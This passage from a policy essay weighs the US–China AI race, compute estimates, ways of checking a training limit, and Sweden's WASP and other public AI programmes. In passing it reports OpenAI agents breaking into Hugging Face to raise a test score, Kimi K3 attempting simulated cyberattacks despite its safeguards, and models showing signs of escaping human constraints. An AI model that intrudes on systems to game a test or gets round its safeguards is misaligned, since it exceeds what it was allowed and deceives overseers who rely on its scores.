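| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", but the differences are too large for moderate errors to matter. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about one-eighth, so US developers can also match or beat a rival's model with much less compute.

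A rough calculation shows how much the shortage slows training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which developers might use 40 percent in practice. If all of Horinger worked on a single run, it would need about 24 days to train a model the size of GPT-5 and six months for one the size of Grok 4. Colossus 2, at its November size, would need little more than a day for the first and ten days for the second. A Chinese developer can therefore train a large model, but an American one with more compute can try many more ideas in the same time and has more chips left over to serve customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) emphasised this second advantage. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, which was too early by Epoch AI's index, but that America's larger stock of chips would still help it to use AI throughout the economy.

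Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, because it competes with these companies and has urged tighter controls, but its figures are specific enough to take seriously.

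A rival can learn a lot even without access to a model. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which used the same general approach.

The China objection is weaker if Chinese progress depends as heavily on copying American models as the committee believes. An American pause would then also slow China, because there would be fewer new models to copy. Chinese developers could still reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, and with a gap of three to eight months, a six-month pause might be long enough. Beyond that level, they would have to advance without American models to copy and with a fraction of the compute. If the United States paused alone, it would therefore probably lose most of its lead, but China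 would be less likely to gain a large one while the controls held.

### What China is trying to do

China's official plans focus mostly on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for human-level AI. Chinese spending is also lower than one would expect in an all-out race. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years, and later said it would spend more. Amazon plans to spend four times Alibaba's original figure in 2026 alone.

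Some Chinese executives say they want to build superhuman systems. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that his company is pursuing general intelligence. Other Chinese technology leaders played down talk of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Neither kind of statement is very reliable, because executives have reason to sound ambitious when they want investors and modest when they fear tighter export controls.

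Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find neither the talk nor the secrecy they would expect from a state in such a race. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. This evidence can only cover public behaviour, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside, except that it would need a great many chips, which China lacks.

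The House committee describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Its chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) also suggests that America's strategy of building the most capable models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. This would be a contest for customers and influence. A government that hoped to gain a decisive advantage by keeping its best models to itself would have little reason to publish them.

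Chinese officials have recently spoken more about safety. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*.

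There are good reasons to doubt that these statements will change what developers do. An essay in a party journal is not binding, and faster legislation may not limit training. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while expressing concern about them. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters within days. Beijing's rules on chatbots did delay releases, but their main purpose was to control information.

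The essay may still matter for negotiations with Washington, because Chinese leaders who fear losing control of AI have their own reason to want a limit.

### What Washington says and does

American leaders talk about a race far more openly. The White House called its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race* and made "dominance in this global race" its main goal. JD Vance sympathised with advocates of caution as a senator in 2023, but as vice president he warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ somewhat from those of its users. Arbel and Tokson collect these statements, along with a warning from the Democrats' leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, that a country behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

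President Trump was still using this language in September 2026, when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. Neither his administration's voluntary review of new models nor that month's safety accord limits how fast anyone may train them.

The administration's actions are less consistent than its words. It has repeatedly loosened export controls and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government that believed the winner of a race to superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to help its rival catch up. Commercial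 interests seem to have outweighed that belief, or perhaps few officials hold it firmly.

There is better evidence of a declared race on the American side than on the Chinese side, although American opponents of a common rule often justify light regulation by pointing to a Chinese sprint. China might join the race in response to the United States. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself and the other sees the weapons as a threat.

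### The argument that there is no race

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think the idea of an AI race is mistaken. They first argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the race to the Moon. A state that gains a military advantage will keep it only until its rival catches up, unless the state conquers, disables or threatens to annihilate that rival. Arbel and Tokson write that officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

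They also argue that racing ahead helps rivals advance, because knowledge of AI spreads through publications, departing employees, distillation and theft. Google published the design of the Transformer, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They accept that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography, but say these depend on factories and practical skills that are harder to copy.

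Their economic argument is that AI has few network effects, meaning that a product doesn't become much more useful as more people use it, as a social network does. Customers can switch models easily, and many prefer a cheaper or faster model to the most capable one. Leading in AI would therefore benefit a country in the same way as leading in any other competitive industry. They think this benefit is worth having, but that governments should still weigh costs and benefits as they do for medicines or cars.

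Finally, they think the language of a race does damage because it encourages haste, gives developers an excuse to neglect safety, and pushes commanders to hand decisions to machines because machines are faster. If officials abandoned the metaphor, they expect that companies would still compete but would have more time to test their systems, and that international agreements would become easier to imagine.

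The measured gap supports much of this argument. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones despite how much American companies have spent. But the argument is weaker for compute, where the American lead has lasted and depends on the kind of factories that Arbel and Tokson treat as an exception. Dropping the metaphor also would not end the rivalry among companies.

### Why a lead might still matter

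The best reply is that even a short lead can be dangerous. Suppose AI begins to automate research and makes it ten times faster. A country seven months behind would then be behind by almost six years of progress at the old rate. While that gap lasted, the leader might find ways into its rival's networks, or fix the weaknesses in its own, before the rival could respond. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise treats the pursuit of advanced AI as the real purpose of export controls, and chips as only the means.

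Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, and think that hardware and electricity would soon hold the leader back. The follower would then catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But China is weakest in hardware, so a bottleneck there might slow it more than the leader. Qi's suggestion that self-improvement is already helping American companies to pull away also counts somewhat against their view. Their account is probably right unless self-improvement leads to lasting acceleration, in which case a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

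Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety, much as some participants in the 2023 debate on pausing had suggested, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China stands by while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or loses a conflict in which the damage is bearable. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to slow down, and they doubt that the present one does. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States, even if it restrained one abroad.

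A lead gives no protection against an uncontrollable system, so the security argument supports keeping China behind better than it supports training faster. Export controls and stronger protection against theft preserve a lead without requiring any American developer to cut its testing, though China may well see the controls as hostile.

### What each country could check

Under a limit on AI, each government would need a way to check that the other was complying. Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger is a useful test of this because they had no access to the site and relied on satellite images and public documents.

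Cottier and Bye began by counting and measuring the cooling units on and around the buildings. These show roughly how much heat a building can get rid of, and so how much power its computers can use. Buildings in one zone had very few cooling towers and so probably held no powerful AI chips. Four others together had capacity for 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a tower and the coloured blur of moving fans suggested that some were running. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside.

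The method found a large AI site and gave a reasonable idea of its size, but not an accurate count. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so by the calculation above, training a model the size of GPT-5 at Horinger could take anything from two weeks to nearly eight. Estimates for the whole country are even less certain. According to Everlyn and colleagues, published figures for China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

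How well outsiders could check a limit depends on what it covers:

| Limit | What outsiders can check now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres above a stated size | Construction, power supply and cooling, from satellite images | A way to find many small or hidden sites |
| A maximum number of chips | A rough range for each large site | Records from chip makers, and inspectors who can count |
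| No training run above a stated amount of compute | Very little | Access to the site's records, or monitoring devices in the chips |
| No release of models above a stated capability | Public releases, which either side can test | Agreement on the tests |
| No use of AI to speed up AI research inside a company | Almost nothing | Inspectors inside the company |

The pause letter asked for the third of these, which is among the hardest to check. From the air, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without something like the customer checks that banks do. Rental also makes checking harder. Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI and Reflection all use chips in Colossus 2, so a Chinese inspector who had counted every chip there would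 still not know which company was training what.

Imperfect checks can still be useful. If inspectors could reliably find every site as large as Horinger, a government that cheated would have to train on smaller, scattered clusters, which would be slower and reduce what it gained. Rendall and colleagues warn that this protection would weaken over time, because better algorithms are likely to let developers build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware. DeepSeek-R1's small training budget suggests the problem is real. A compute limit would have to become stricter every few years to provide the same protection, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

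## Sweden's WASP and other national AI programmes

Most countries have no frontier developer and little prospect of one, but many have a national AI programme. Sweden's is a useful case because it is large for a country of about ten million people, and because some of its leaders and researchers publicly opposed the pause proposed in 2023. The Swedish programme probably couldn't have changed OpenAI's pace by much. But other governments have chosen different kinds of programme, and some economists think the right kind of public developer could make private ones more careful.

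### What WASP does

In May 2015 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private charity that bears the name of a Swedish banking and industrial family, announced a SEK 1.8 billion research programme on autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles and robots. It soon expanded to include software and, by 2018, AI, becoming the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP). In a report on its first ten years, WASP describes itself as Sweden's largest research programme ever and gives a budget of SEK 6.5 billion until 2031. On its website, WASP now gives a total of SEK 7.2 billion and says the programme will continue until at least 2034. The foundation provides SEK 6.2 billion of this, and universities and Swedish companies provide the rest.

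WASP mainly trains and recruits researchers. By April 2025 it had admitted more than 740 doctoral students, and more than 180 had graduated. It aims to produce 600 PhD graduates in all, including at least 150 who work for a company during their studies. Ericsson, Saab, Scania, Volvo and ABB are among the companies with the most such students. By May 2026 WASP had also brought 83 senior researchers to Swedish universities. Its standard offer pays a recruit's salary for four years, along with one or two doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. About 80 companies and public bodies take part in the programme, and the foundation has donated a supercomputer, Berzelius, for its research.

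WASP's ten-year report justifies the programme's founding on the grounds that other countries were investing in AI, Sweden risked falling behind, and "it was urgent to get in the race". WASP wrote this in 2025 about the 2010s, so its founders may not have talked this way at the time. Countries in this race were competing for skills and industrial strength, and one that came tenth would still have gained a good deal. Such a race does not require anyone to release an untested system before a rival does.

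### The budget beside Google's

SEK 6.5 billion from 2015 to 2031 averages about SEK 400 million a year, and the newer total, which runs until 2034, averages slightly less. At a rounded rate of ten kronor to the dollar, WASP costs about $40 million a year.

Google's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 5,000 times WASP's yearly budget.

The comparison is a little unfair to WASP, since Google spends its money on buildings and chips, many of them for cloud customers, while WASP mostly pays salaries. But it does show how little frontier training a programme of this kind could fund. WASP's total budget over nearly two decades is about $720 million. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so WASP could pay for a few at most, and only by giving up all its other work.

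### How WASP's chair answered the pause letter

Shortly after the letter appeared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) interviewed Sara Mazur, who chaired WASP's board and was deputy head of the foundation that funded it. In IVA's *Open AI research the only way forward*, she welcomed the debate but said of stopping the technology for six months, "I don't even know if it would be possible." No global pause followed the letter.

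Mazur read the letter as showing "a need to expand research". She argued that lawmakers need knowledge to write good rules and that open research provides it. She accepted that elected politicians should decide, but said experts had to be involved because a layman would find it hard to judge how to regulate AI well.

The interviewer asked whether a pause would affect GPT-SW3, a language model for the Nordic languages that WASP was building with the research institute RISE and AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. Mazur was not worried. She said that GPT-SW3 was academic research rather than a commercial product, and that, unlike with most generative models, both the model and its results were open.

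Her distinction was real, but the letter did not make it. Its signatories wanted to pause the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, regardless of who was training it or why. A dangerous model would be no safer if a university trained it. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $78 million of compute, about two years of WASP's entire budget, so GPT-SW3 was almost certainly far below the limit. WASP could have supported the pause without interrupting its own work.

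The argument about knowledge is better, though it doesn't count against a pause. The signatories had also asked for more safety research, and a government can fund that while forbidding the largest training runs. Mazur worried that caution might "prevent harmless research" that could save lives. Nobody in the debate wanted that, but they disagreed about whether the largest training runs were harmless. WASP had little direct experience of that question because it had no such runs of its own.

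### Governance "instead" of a pause

Two other Wallenberg foundations fund WASP-HS, WASP's sister programme for the humanities and social sciences. It has SEK 765 million for 2019–2031 and about 250 researchers and doctoral students, according to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*. They study subjects such as responsibility for AI decisions, political communication and the use of algorithms at work.

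Six researchers at Swedish universities answered the letter in *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI*, published by WASP-HS (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023). They argued that more work on governance and steadier funding for open research on AI's effects on society would do more about the dangers of large models than a pause. They also wanted to deal with AI's actual effects "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks" from superintelligence. They shared this view with the American critics whose main concern was concentrated power, but wrote more about research funding and less about breaking the dominance of large companies.

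The six named WASP-HS itself as an example of the research they wanted. Their recommendation may still be good, but the programme was publishing an argument for the kind of funding it receives. One of the six, Helena Lindgren of Umeå University, later praised WASP in its ten-year report for its "profound impact" on her research environment, which had grown mainly through WASP funding and recruitment.

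The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reviews some evidence on whether alarm about superintelligence distracts from present harms in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023, and found that AI ethics, the field concerned with current harms, had gained substantially by the end of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about extreme risks gave more support to work on present harms. Many other things happened to AI in 2023, so the first result is weak evidence about causes, and Häggström is himself a party to the dispute between people who study current harms and people who study extreme risks, but both results count against the claim that such alarm is a distraction.

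### The exchange in *Göteborgs-Posten*

The Swedish argument had begun a month before the letter, in the Gothenburg newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*. On 18 February 2023, Häggström published an article whose title translates as "Leading AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity's survival". Six days later, Devdatt Dubhashi, Moa Johansson and David Sumpter replied, telling him in their title not to spread scare propaganda. On 27 February, Häggström answered that the research elite was convinced AI could soon become smarter than people.

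*AI*, an article that spring in the University of Gothenburg's staff magazine, GU Journal, presented the views of Häggström and Johansson. Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI at Chalmers University of Technology, thought ChatGPT was impressive but "nowhere near general intelligence". She said there was no scientific evidence that language models wanted to replace humans, and that making a neural network larger would not necessarily produce superintelligence. She was more concerned about false information, fraud, political manipulation and energy use. Häggström thought general intelligence would most likely arrive within a decade, possibly as soon as the next year, but said it might take 20 or 30 years. Both he and Johansson wanted legislation.

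Johansson's description of the ChatGPT of 2023 was fair. Her doubt about larger networks has held up less well, because developers have kept scaling their models with great success. Her point about motives was also less reassuring than it sounded. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so to get a better test score, which required no wish to replace humanity.

Wickberg (2023), another Swedish academic, argued more bluntly in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* that only the technology companies profited from the image of a dangerous superintelligence.

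It is unclear whether Häggström's three critics had an interest in research funding, as Mazur and WASP-HS did. Dubhashi and Johansson both worked in data science and AI at Chalmers, whose division of that name grew largely through WASP's recruitment and project money, according to the ten-year report. This connects WASP with their colleagues and workplace, but it doesn't show that either of them held a WASP grant, and there is no public evidence here that Sumpter did. The associate professor called Johansson who thanks WASP in the report for his professorship is a different person, Fredrik Johansson. Membership of WASP's graduate school isn't proof of WASP funding either, because the school admits students funded from elsewhere. Häggström also works at Chalmers, and WASP has paid for a great deal of mathematics in Sweden, but this evidently didn't make him an opponent of the pause.

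The critics were not simply supporters of the industry. A few months before the exchange, Dubhashi had written about "seeking an artificial intelligence reset" in *Can Universities Combat the 'Wrong Kind of AI'?* (2022).

### Why Häggström changed his mind about halting AI

At the end of a 2021 book on the risks of AI, Häggström himself had advised readers against calling for a halt. He wasn't sure that the benefits of more AI outweighed the dangers, but he thought the incentives to continue were so strong that a halt was highly unrealistic. Anyone who demanded one would stand "in opposition to an entire world", so it made more sense to try to influence the technology's direction. He later quoted this passage on his blog and called it misguided, though he described the book as "otherwise fairly reasonable".

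This was close to what Mazur said in 2023. By then Häggström had signed the pause letter without hesitation. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an international agreement banning such research indefinitely, with rules as strict as those for nuclear weapons.

The incentives hadn't weakened in the meantime, and if anything ChatGPT had strengthened them. But his estimate of the danger and how soon it might come had changed. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"; Fri Tanke, 2023), an afterword he wrote in September 2023 for a new edition of the book, he gave much more credence than before to the idea that larger models and more compute could lead all the way to AI that develops technology without people. He also thought competition could push OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to neglect safety despite their stated ideals. He added that people should neither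 ignore nor exaggerate Chinese competition, because Chinese companies lacked the resources to take the initiative for at least a few years. In his 2024 essay he gave another reason to slow down, which was that nobody had a convincing plan for making superintelligent AI share human goals.

He could consistently change his advice without changing his mind about the difficulty. A very small chance of stopping something may be well worth pursuing if the danger is extinction within a decade, even if it would hardly be worth it for a mild and distant danger.

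Häggström also came to think that describing a halt as unrealistic helps to make it so. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he recalls a podcast in which Adam Cwejman, political editor of *Göteborgs-Posten*, listed the political and commercial obstacles and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström agreed that the obstacles existed, but thought it too early to call them insurmountable when hardly anyone had tried to remove them. The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has yet, because although companies, governments and courts have delayed some AI systems, nobody has seriously attempted an international halt that could show how one fails.

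### Trained people, published papers and chips

A national programme could influence a race to deploy without joining one, most likely through the people it trains, because top AI researchers are scarce. Ferguson counted them in the hundreds, fewer than the 740 doctoral students WASP has admitted. Only a small fraction of those students will ever reach that level, but even that fraction could matter to a company. WASP also has agreements with Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, which are obvious routes to an American developer.

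The careers WASP celebrates, however, are outside frontier AI development. One of its alumni of the year runs a forestry automation company, another was on the team that won an American robotics contest for underground environments, and a third teaches at Chalmers. Most of its industrial students work for companies that make vehicles, telecoms equipment, aircraft or medicines. If some graduates join frontier developers, they probably speed up the whole industry slightly without changing who is ahead. WASP also has the opposite effect, since each of its 83 senior recruits chose a Swedish university over other options.

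WASP's researchers produced 2,242 publications from 2016 to 2023, nearly half with co-authors abroad and a quarter with co-authors in industry. Any developer can use the results, and some of the research aims to make AI algorithms more efficient. Greater efficiency helps a company with a million chips at least as much as a university with a few hundred. It would also weaken any international limit on compute.

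But a published idea does little to speed up a race until somebody with enough money scales it up, as OpenAI did with Google's Transformer. WASP's share of the responsibility for any particular frontier model is therefore probably tiny, though nobody has measured it.

Compute is the weakest of these channels. Berzelius is valuable to Swedish researchers, who could not otherwise train sizeable models. But if WASP spent its whole yearly budget on chips at $30,000 each, it would get about 1,300. If those chips performed like Nvidia's H100 and were used for nothing else, they would take nearly four years to train a model the size of GPT-5, compared with little more than a day on SpaceX's Colossus 2.

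### From GPT-SW3 to SE.LLMA

In February 2026, the Swedish government and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation launched a new language-model project, SE.LLMA, at a press conference. According to WASP's *WARA AI-TRICS*, the project will train models that perform well in Swedish and evaluate how well they handle Sweden's culture, history, principles and norms. The project has promised to respect copyright. WASP has placed it in a new research arena, where universities and companies will work together on industrial data using large computers. The project is still in preparation and is collecting the names of possible participants.

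These aims have little to do with the race for the most capable model. A model can be excellent at Swedish legal terms and still be far behind the frontier in programming or mathematics. The promise about copyright is also a handicap that developers in a hurry have tended to avoid, because it rules out some of the text they trained on.

Sweden still has understandable reasons for wanting its own model. If Swedish schools, courts and newspapers depend on three American companies, those companies decide what to charge, which topics to block, and when to withdraw old versions. A Swedish model would give some customers an alternative, which would slightly reduce the concentration of power. It would hardly affect the race, because no frontier developer would hurry to beat it.

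That could change if every medium-sized country built a model and kept trying to catch up. Häggström saw a similar danger in Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 for anyone to develop further. It was less capable than the leading models, but he thought publishing it invited more competitors into an already crowded race. Llama 2 came from one of the richest companies in the world, and many developers built on it. GPT-SW3 and SE.LLMA are too specialised to draw in many competitors.

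### Race language and safety research

WASP's leaders often speak of competitiveness. Mazur told IVA that the programme strengthened Sweden in fields "where global advances are being made at tremendous speed", and the ten-year report promises a "competitive edge". The AI Now Institute had warned that such language leads politicians to treat AI companies as national assets. There is little evidence of this effect in Sweden. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied the Swedish debate before and after ChatGPT and propose that an elite outside party politics led it while politicians were relatively silent. Moa Johansson, one of the co-authors, had taken part in the debate herself.

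If they are right, programmes like WASP matter politically more for their experts than for their slogans. Journalists who want to know whether a pause makes sense will call a professor, and WASP has funded many of the professors. The professors don't necessarily agree with their funder, but a foundation's choice of subjects affects which kinds of expertise the country has when the question arises. A country with hundreds of specialists in robotics and very few in the control of superhuman AI will probably hear more about robotics.

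Some of WASP's research does concern safety. Its software groups test and verify autonomous systems, its mathematicians try to explain when neural networks are reliable, and in 2023 it funded five cybersecurity projects with up to SEK 20 million each. Mazur put its total investment in cybersecurity at SEK 200 million. Better security would make it harder to steal models, and verification methods could help the outside auditors whom the White House accord requires. But most of this work is about whether a truck stops when it should or whether a program contains errors. A company would need other methods as well to find out whether its newest model would deceive the people testing it.

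WASP's most useful contribution is probably the independent experts it trains. Auditors and government agencies need people who understand the technology and don't depend on OpenAI or Google for their careers. Universities no longer build leading models, and without programmes such as WASP they would have trouble training people to examine models built elsewhere.

### What other governments have paid for

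Britain chose to test frontier models instead of building one. In 2023 its government set up a taskforce on frontier AI with an initial £100 million, about three times what WASP spends in a year. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests models such as Kimi K3 for dangerous abilities before or after release. This testing affects the race directly because it makes neglect of safety easier to see. But the institute depends largely on companies for early access, and it can't order them to delay a release.

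Two Swiss federal universities, in Lausanne and Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its parameters, training data and methods, which gave outsiders far more to inspect than most makers of "open" models do. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Outsiders still can't learn what a company's unreleased model will do by inspecting an open model that is a year or more behind the frontier.

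The European Union's main contribution is shared compute. The EU and its member states buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC joint undertaking and divide the computing time among researchers and companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if each chip had the computing power of three H100s, one site would have about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

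Shared compute lowers the cost of entry, which should reduce the concentration of power but could also add developers to the race. For now, the new European developers would be too far behind to worry the leaders. A public owner of chips can also refuse computing time to anyone who won't submit a model for testing, a power that private owners rarely use. Such conditions would let Europe add developers without leaving the level of safety up to them.

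The US government has so far left the development of frontier models to companies. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to science through the Department of Energy, and the White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary promises by companies. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the government pursue artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

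A single project would end the rivalry among American companies, and it might be easier to protect from theft than several projects. It is much less clear whether it would ease the rivalry with China. The online essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* concludes that the United States might either speed up or slow down. A government with no domestic competitor could test for longer. It might also use the combined chips and staff of all its companies to develop AI as fast as possible, openly aiming to control AI development everywhere, and China would have good reason to see that as a threat. A single project would also concentrate power more than any company merger could.

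### How a cautious public developer could slow private ones

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list "cautious public entry" among the policies that can improve the outcome of a race to general intelligence. In their model, more competitors normally make the race faster and more dangerous. But the Harris School of Public Policy explains that a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The school adds that Switzerland is "advancing a similar model", presumably a reference to Apertus.

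A public rival could change a company's choice by making defeat less bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 if it wins and all goes well, and loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A winner that hurried causes a catastrophe 20 percent of the time and a careful one 5 percent, so a win is worth 4 on average if the company hurried and 8.5 if it was careful. Against a single equally strong rival, the company wins half the time if it hurries and a fifth of the time if it is careful.

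What it should do depends on what happens when it loses:

| Rival | Average value to the company when the rival wins | Payoff from hurrying | Payoff from care | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private company that hurries and keeps the gains | −4 | 0 | −1.5 | Hurry |
| A careful public developer that keeps the gains | −1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Hurry |
| A careful public developer that shares the gains, worth 3 to the company | 1.85 | 2.9 | 3.2 | Care |

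By being careful, the company gives up three wins in ten to its rival. This is a terrible trade if the rival is a reckless private company, but a good one if it is a public developer that is careful and shares the benefits. In this example, the public rival's care alone isn't enough to make the trade worthwhile, because the company still loses everything commercially. It could be enough if the prize were smaller or the catastrophe worse.

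The example also assumes that the public developer is as likely to win as a private one, which is not true of most national programmes. The company prefers care only if losing is worth more than 1 to it on average. If it also has reckless private rivals, and its own chances of winning stay the same, the public developer would have to win about 85 percent of the races that the company loses. A public model that never wins does not change the calculation. Apertus and SE.LLMA may serve their users well, but they give OpenAI no reason to expect that a careful developer will win.

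A serious public developer would therefore have to be near the frontier, and even a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would be 125 times what WASP spends in a year. Sweden could not afford that alone, but a group of European countries could if they wanted to. LAION proposed a version of this in 2023, an international laboratory with 100,000 chips, which would now be too small.

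Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. Buying or taking over an existing developer would fit this advice better than creating a new one alongside the three leaders, because it would not add a competitor. The government would also start with the staff and chips it needed. But it would have to persuade or compel the owners to sell, and decide who should control the developer afterwards.

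Private rivals would then have to believe that the public developer would stay careful. OpenAI is a discouraging precedent. Elon Musk backed it at the start as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, but its need for money drew it into the race it was supposed to improve. A public developer wouldn't need customers, but it would need politicians to renew its budget every year, and many of them would ask why it was behind. Given that pressure, rivals would have little reason to trust a promise in a press release. A law forbidding the developer to train beyond a stated level without the consent of outside evaluators would be more convincing, particularly if it came with many years of funding.

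Finally, the public developer would have to keep some of its work secret. If it published its most capable models, as the Swiss researchers did and as Mazur wanted for Sweden, less careful companies could build on them, and anyone could remove the safeguards. It could publish its safety research, but it would have to guard its parameters and its methods for increasing capability about as closely as OpenAI does. Voters would then be paying for a system whose details they were not allowed to see.
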